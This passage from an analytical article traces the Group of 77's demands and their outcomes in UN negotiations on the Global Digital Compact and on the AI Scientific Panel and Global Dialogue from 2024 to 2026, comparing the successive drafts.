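Alexander's article did not mention that developing countries had objected, and listed only the United States and its allies. Their reasons are fairly clear from DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024), which points to the new institutions for AI, the plans for follow-up and a proposed digital office in New York.

No copy of the Group's objection letter is known to be public, so its reasons can only be guessed. It had several possible grounds for objecting to Rev3. The co-facilitators had removed the fund, downgraded the UN's role and deleted a reference to the Tunis Agenda from the paragraph on Internet governance. They had also not taken up the Group's demand on sanctions in either Rev2 or Rev3. Surasky reported that states had reopened the paragraphs on Internet governance, AI governance and follow-up. He did not list the paragraph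 on AI financing, although its wording later changed.

DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) found that in Rev4 the co-facilitators had restored "enhanced cooperation", the Tunis phrase about governments' role in Internet policy that the Group had championed in 2023. Alexander (2024), in a message to the same mailing list, wrote that the draft also gave the ITU a larger role and based follow-up more on existing mechanisms. These changes fit what the Group had asked for, but Russia had also objected and may have wanted some of the same things.

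The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, commented on Rev3 in August. It argued that AI governance and capacity-building "should remain part of the GDC", which suggests it thought the AI chapter might still be cut. It also wanted countries to remain able to regulate data flows across their borders.

Civil-society groups had less information. On 19 July, ECNL and its co-signatories complained that the co-facilitators had not published Rev3, although they had published the earlier drafts, and criticised the Compact's treatment of human rights. DNSRF, a research foundation, counted three months in which outsiders had no chance to comment, until a session of two-minute statements on 22 August. The Group bears some responsibility for this. In February it had "strongly" insisted that member states continue to drive the process, arguing that states should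 own their development pathways, and had asked the co-facilitators how far stakeholders would take part in the intergovernmental stage.

The co-facilitators called informal consultations on the disputed passages for 19 August, according to *GDC updates* (2024), a mailing-list message by Veni Markovski of ICANN, which coordinates Internet domain names. Rev4 went out about a week later, with a deadline for objections of 3 p.m. on 29 August. This silence procedure also failed, but different states objected. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) names Russia and three members of the Group, India, Eritrea and Iran, and reports that they mainly opposed references to human rights and the condemnation of Internet shutdowns. It is the only known source for the names. The Internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who wrote it, followed the talks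 closely but from outside, and he gave the July deadline incorrectly by one day.

If he is right, the episode shows a limit to the Group's unity. Members can agree on development and still differ over what governments may do to the Internet at home, and any of them can break silence alone despite a common position. India had apparently done so in July, when Disspain listed it separately from the Group. Surasky had also heard of clashes within the Group.

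The objectors were asking for more than the Group had in February, when it wanted the Compact to reaffirm states' right to set "their national rules for Internet usage", in conformity with international law. The co-facilitators had already moved towards the Group's position in Rev4. They dropped the tests of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination for restrictions on access, and asked instead that restrictions follow national legislation and comply with international law. It is not known whether the Group as a whole was satisfied with Rev4 or could not agree on an objection. The adopted Compact retained the promise to refrain from Internet shutdowns.

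### The text adopted on 22 September

After more talks in early September, world leaders adopted the Compact along with the Pact for the Future. The following compares the drafts and the final text with the Group's February demands.

| Demand, February 2024 | Rev2, 26 June | Rev3, 11 July | Adopted, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading UN role in AI governance | "Critical role" | "Important role" | "Important role" |
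| Equal participation | "Full and equal representation of all countries" | Same | Same |
| AI capacity-building | Help with "AI talent, data and compute capacities" | Help with "AI capacities" | As in Rev3 |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | Same | Same |
| Financing mechanisms | A Global Fund for AI | Financing options | Voluntary options that take a fund into account |
| Measurable commitments (example: digital skills) | Basic skills for at least 80 percent of people | "Maximum coverage" | "Maximum coverage" |

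The Group did best on participation and on pre-emption, which the table leaves out. The Compact has a full AI chapter and commits to creating two bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, that were not in the March resolution. The Compact also includes technology transfer, but not on the terms the Group wanted. In February the Group had asked for transfer "on favorable terms", whereas "mutually agreed" terms allow the owner of a technology to refuse or set a price.

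Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, said little about AI in the G77 statement that day. She welcomed an "Annual Global Dialogue" on AI governance "under the auspices of the UN" but did not mention the Panel or the financing request. Her speechwriters had probably worked from Rev2, the June draft, because her wording matches it. The adopted text drops "annual" and places the Dialogue "within the United Nations".

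She regretted that the Pact "falls short" on means of implementation, but she said this in a passage about climate change, not as the Group's verdict on the Compact. The leaders left negotiators to decide, during the Assembly session that had opened that month, who would sit on the Panel, how often the Dialogue would meet and who would pay for both.

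## The 2025 resolution on the AI Panel and Dialogue

Talks on the two AI bodies promised in the Compact began on 17 January 2025, run by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. The Group did not yet have a detailed plan. Iraq's delegation, speaking for the G77 that day, talked mostly about the digital divide. It asked for the Dialogue to have open participation and "a strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the results.

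### The Group's design

A month later, in its statement of 19 February, the G77 proposed modelling the Panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Government representatives would form a plenary. Member states would elect a bureau, with seats spread fairly among the regions. Independent scientists would sit in working groups after a nomination and review process like the IPCC's.

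The Panel would mostly summarise existing research, but the Group also wanted it to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly for developing countries. The Group suggested five subjects under "opportunities", such as AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, and only one, "potential risks of emerging systems", under "risks".

The comparison with the IPCC fit poorly on timing. The IPCC takes years over each full assessment, partly because governments approve the summaries line by line. The Group wanted annual reports on AI as well as quarterly digests, but did not say whether governments would have to approve them. If approval were required, the Panel probably could not publish every three months.

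The Dialogue would have two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and one for academics, companies and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions. The Group wanted the Dialogue to lead to "policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks, and international cooperation mechanisms".

In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities*, issued on 28 February 2025, the co-facilitators instead suggested that a selection committee oversee an open nomination process for the Panel. They described the Dialogue's two tracks as "connected" and proposed combining the Dialogue with existing meetings.

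In its statement of 14 March, the Group rejected all three suggestions. It called a selection committee unnecessary because states would elect the bureau and a merit-based process would select the scientists. It objected to "connected" tracks because governments "should lead policy discussions" and everyone else should provide insights. It also did not want the Dialogue reduced to a "coordination mechanism" for other UN work on AI.

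It also made requests of its own, asking that the Panel run fellowships or training programmes for developing countries, as the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity do, and that all states be able to see who was funding the two bodies. It asked that the Dialogue not move to a new location every year, because this could make it harder for developing countries to take part, and it saw no need for a high-level review of either body.

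### Who would choose the Panel

The co-facilitators changed the method of appointment twice before settling on one in June, and they changed the clause on the Dialogue's outcome in every revision.

| Text | Choosing the Panel | Nominations by member states | Outcome of the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Invited for the 20 experts, along with other nominations | Co-chairs' summary |
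| Rev1, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members | For half of the committee | A declaration adopted by the Assembly |
| Rev2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40; Assembly appoints | "Due consideration", along with "other nominations" | Co-chairs' summaries, and a chapter in the Compact's review |
| Rev3, 24 June | As in Rev2, without the word "closed" | As in Rev2 | An Assembly resolution |
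| Rev4, 17 July | As in Rev3 | No mention | A negotiated declaration |
| Adopted, 26 August | As in Rev3 | "Due consideration", with no mention of others | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Under the zero draft, governments would elect only the weaker of two committees. According to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General would define the research areas and oversee everything the Panel published, while the 40 elected advisers would "contribute". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) liked the small expert committee because it could keep up with the technology, and wanted company scientists among its members.

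After five readings, the co-facilitators replaced the two committees with a single Panel. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes an Independent Appointment Committee that would choose the Panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint half of that committee, and states would nominate the other half and elect them in a new "Plenary on AI". The Plenary, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and decide when and where to hold the next Dialogue. This draft came closest to the Group's design because it would have given governments a standing body for AI, but the appointment committee closely resembled the selection committee the Group had already rejected.

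Rev2 of the UN General Assembly text, three weeks later, omitted both. Under that draft, the Secretary-General would hold an open call for candidates and send the Assembly a finished list.

The Group then refused to support the draft, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published on 17 June by Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation following the talks. GPD reported that the Group wanted different institutional arrangements that would give priority to helping developing countries shape their own AI policies, laws and regulation. GPD also disliked Rev2, but because it thought the appointment process had become too "state-centric". It preferred the committee in Rev1.

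In Rev3 the co-facilitators kept the Secretary-General's list and the wording on nominations, and added a limit of two members per nationality. In Rev4 they dropped member states' nominations. The Secretary-General would instead consider candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development, including from developing countries". The limit of two now applied to members with the same affiliation, such as a university or company, rather than the same nationality, so in principle one country could have supplied most of the Panel.

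The resolution the General Assembly adopted was better for the Group on both points. It limits membership by nationality as well as by affiliation, restores "due consideration to nominations from Member States", and drops the "other nominations" that Rev2 and Rev3 had put beside them. Anyone can still answer the open call, but only governments' candidates have an explicit claim to be considered. However, the Secretary-General draws up the list and the Panel's members elect their own co-chairs, so governments have much less control than under the Group's plan.

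### What the Dialogue would produce

The Group wanted the Dialogue to end with an outcome that governments had agreed. Under Rev2, it would have ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, which would not commit governments to anything. The co-facilitators also promised "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the high-level review of the Compact, due in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

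Rev3 of the UN General Assembly text was much more ambitious. Under it, two new co-facilitators would lead consultations on an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which states would adopt before the review. The proposal proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). In Rev4, the resolution became a declaration, which governments would negotiate and companies and civil society could endorse.

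The final version has neither. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", taking into account other participants' contributions. The results will feed into the Compact's review. The clause does not require a negotiated document, although governments could still decide to write one.

ICC, a business group, had wanted participants to exchange experience without being "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". GPD, a civil society group, had wanted the Dialogue to avoid purely state-negotiated results.

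They also had more success than the Group on the two tracks. The resolution provides for a single multistakeholder plenary with a "high-level governmental segment", followed by thematic discussions. Little remains of the separate track for governments except the consultations on common understandings. The Dialogue will also alternate between Geneva and New York, although both cities at least have UN missions that can send a representative.

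### The objection to Rev4

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put Rev4 under silence procedure on 17 July, calling it the "final draft". Somebody almost certainly objected before the deadline the next day, because a fifth revision followed, but no known source identifies who. The fifth revision was dated 1 August, and the President of the General Assembly circulated it with the final draft on 19 August, as the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) records.

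After Rev4, member states' nominations and the limit by nationality were restored, which suited the Group, and it later named nominations among its core priorities. A negotiated declaration was also replaced with consultations, which suited those who wanted the Dialogue to remain a discussion. Both sides may have objected, or a single objection may have reopened the text and allowed everyone to bargain again. Either way, the Group seems to have gained on the Panel and conceded on the Dialogue.

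### Capacity-building without new money

In Rev2, the co-facilitators reduced capacity-building to the phrase "capacity gaps" in a list of topics for the Dialogue. This may be why the Group refused the draft, given what it had asked for in June.

Rev3, released a week after GPD reported the refusal, expanded the two words into a long clause. The Dialogue would now discuss how existing UN and multistakeholder mechanisms could help developing countries gain access to AI applications and build up high-performance computing and related skills. Under a new paragraph, UN agencies would provide "tailored assistance". The timing suggests that the refusal brought about these changes, at least in the text.

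The paragraph on agencies changed again in Rev4. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the new wording as stronger because Rev3's "shall" became "will" in the statement that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue would contribute to capacity-building. This is doubtful, since drafters normally use "shall" for the firmer commitment, and in Rev4 the co-facilitators only encouraged the agencies to consider the two bodies' work. The Assembly adopted that version.

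The resolution provides no money for any of this. The agencies are to act "within their respective mandates and resources", and the Secretary-General must find staff for the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources". Travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. This meets part of the Group's March request for transparency. The fellowships and the Global Fund for AI do not appear in any version from Rev2 onward.

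### Scientific independence and state control

Delegations disagreed about what would make the Panel credible. At the adoption, Denmark's representative said on the EU's behalf that it had consistently given priority to the Panel's scientific independence and to a Dialogue open to all. The worry was that governments would choose experts for their loyalty. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, warned that a Panel chosen by political bargaining could lose its credibility before publishing anything. The article quotes Iran, a Group member, as insisting that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

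The Group's position was less blunt. In March it had called for "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility", with separate roles for states and scientists, and it wanted the scientists to be independent. A good argument for this is that governments are more likely to act on findings from a body they helped to set up, and the IPCC has kept its scientific standing although governments run it. An expert body without state involvement might also draw most of its members from the few countries that lead in AI, which the Group wanted to prevent.

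Its case for separate tracks in the Dialogue was weaker. Companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, as ICC pointed out when it discussed the Panel. Governments that discussed standards by themselves would have been cut off from many of the people who understood the systems.

Critics also complained, fairly, that outside stakeholders had limited access to the negotiations. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists twelve consultations and readings for member states up to June, but only two sessions with outside stakeholders, on 18 February and 2 April. Each lasted a couple of hours, according to Rahimi-Midani. The second was an information session on the zero draft, so outsiders had no scheduled meeting on any of the revisions.

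### The adoption on 26 August 2025

The Assembly adopted the text without a vote as resolution 79/325. The EU and the Group both welcomed the result, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark's representative said it sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant to fast-changing technology.

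Iraq's delegation was more guarded in the G77 statement. It said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" and offered bridging proposals at every stage, but that nobody should mistake this for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. It put capacity-building first, then mentioned participation in nominations, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and the continuity of both bodies under a strong intergovernmental framework.

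The last point probably refers to the review. The Group had said in March that neither body needed a review, but the co-facilitators required one from the zero draft through Rev2. Under the adopted text, the Assembly "may" consider during the Compact's review whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. The Group still called the text "balanced and forward-looking" and joined the consensus.

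A month later, in the G77 statement of 25 September at the launch meeting in New York, Iraq asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" from the Dialogue and no longer mentioned policy recommendations.

### The Panel and the Dialogue in 2026

The Assembly completed its review of WSIS in December 2025. Uruguay took over as chair of the Group for 2026. Talks on the first Dialogue began on 13 January, led by the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In its statement that day, the Group again asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation", in a passage copied almost word for word from Iraq's speech a year earlier. It added that developing countries should be able to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities".

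The Panel's appointment on 12 February was more contentious than the resolution's adoption. The United States called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

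Uruguay told the Assembly that the Group supported the list and regretted the vote (G77 statement, 12 February). Paraguay, a member of the Group, then voted against the list with the United States, and Tunisia, another member, abstained. The Group has 134 members and the list received only 117 votes in favour, so at least 17 members did not vote for it. Most of them were probably absent, which is common in the Assembly.

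Ukraine abstained because of an expert nominated by Russia who, Ukraine said, managed a leading state-owned bank. Critics of state nominations had feared this kind of conflict of interest, though this case concerned one of the 40 members. The United Kingdom asked the Panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

During the spring, the Group gave more attention to the harms of AI than it ever had under Cuba. In its statement of 8 April, it asked for the Dialogue to cover the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes, along with its effects on jobs. It again raised sanctions as an obstacle to developing AI. It also asked about interpretation and speaking time, and what had happened to the travel support that the resolution encouraged donors to provide.

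A month later, in its statement of 8 May, the G77 listed algorithmic bias, surveillance and manipulation among its concerns and argued that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". The Group's first speech on AI had named no harms beyond a wider digital divide. In its statement of 13 May, the Group said there was "no one-size-fits-all model for AI governance" and warned against standards that many countries could not afford to implement, but it still wanted stronger accountability for technology companies.

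The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The Panel presented a preliminary report. In the G77 statement, Uruguay said the report had confirmed what developing countries had long argued, that computing power, data and expertise were concentrated in few hands.

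The Group still considered AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted capacity-building to go beyond isolated training courses and support universities, research centres and regulators. It also wanted the Dialogue to help countries find partners and technical assistance, a more modest aim than the policy recommendations of 2025. It added that member states "must remain at the centre of this process".

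In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) welcomed the consultations before the meeting, in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they regretted the absence of the United States and saw no clear route from discussion to enforceable commitments. They also questioned the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries, since it leaves open who profits from the technology. The Group's whole position rests on that assumption, although by May the Group had begun to ask who bears the costs.

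The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, when its co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on the "common understandings".
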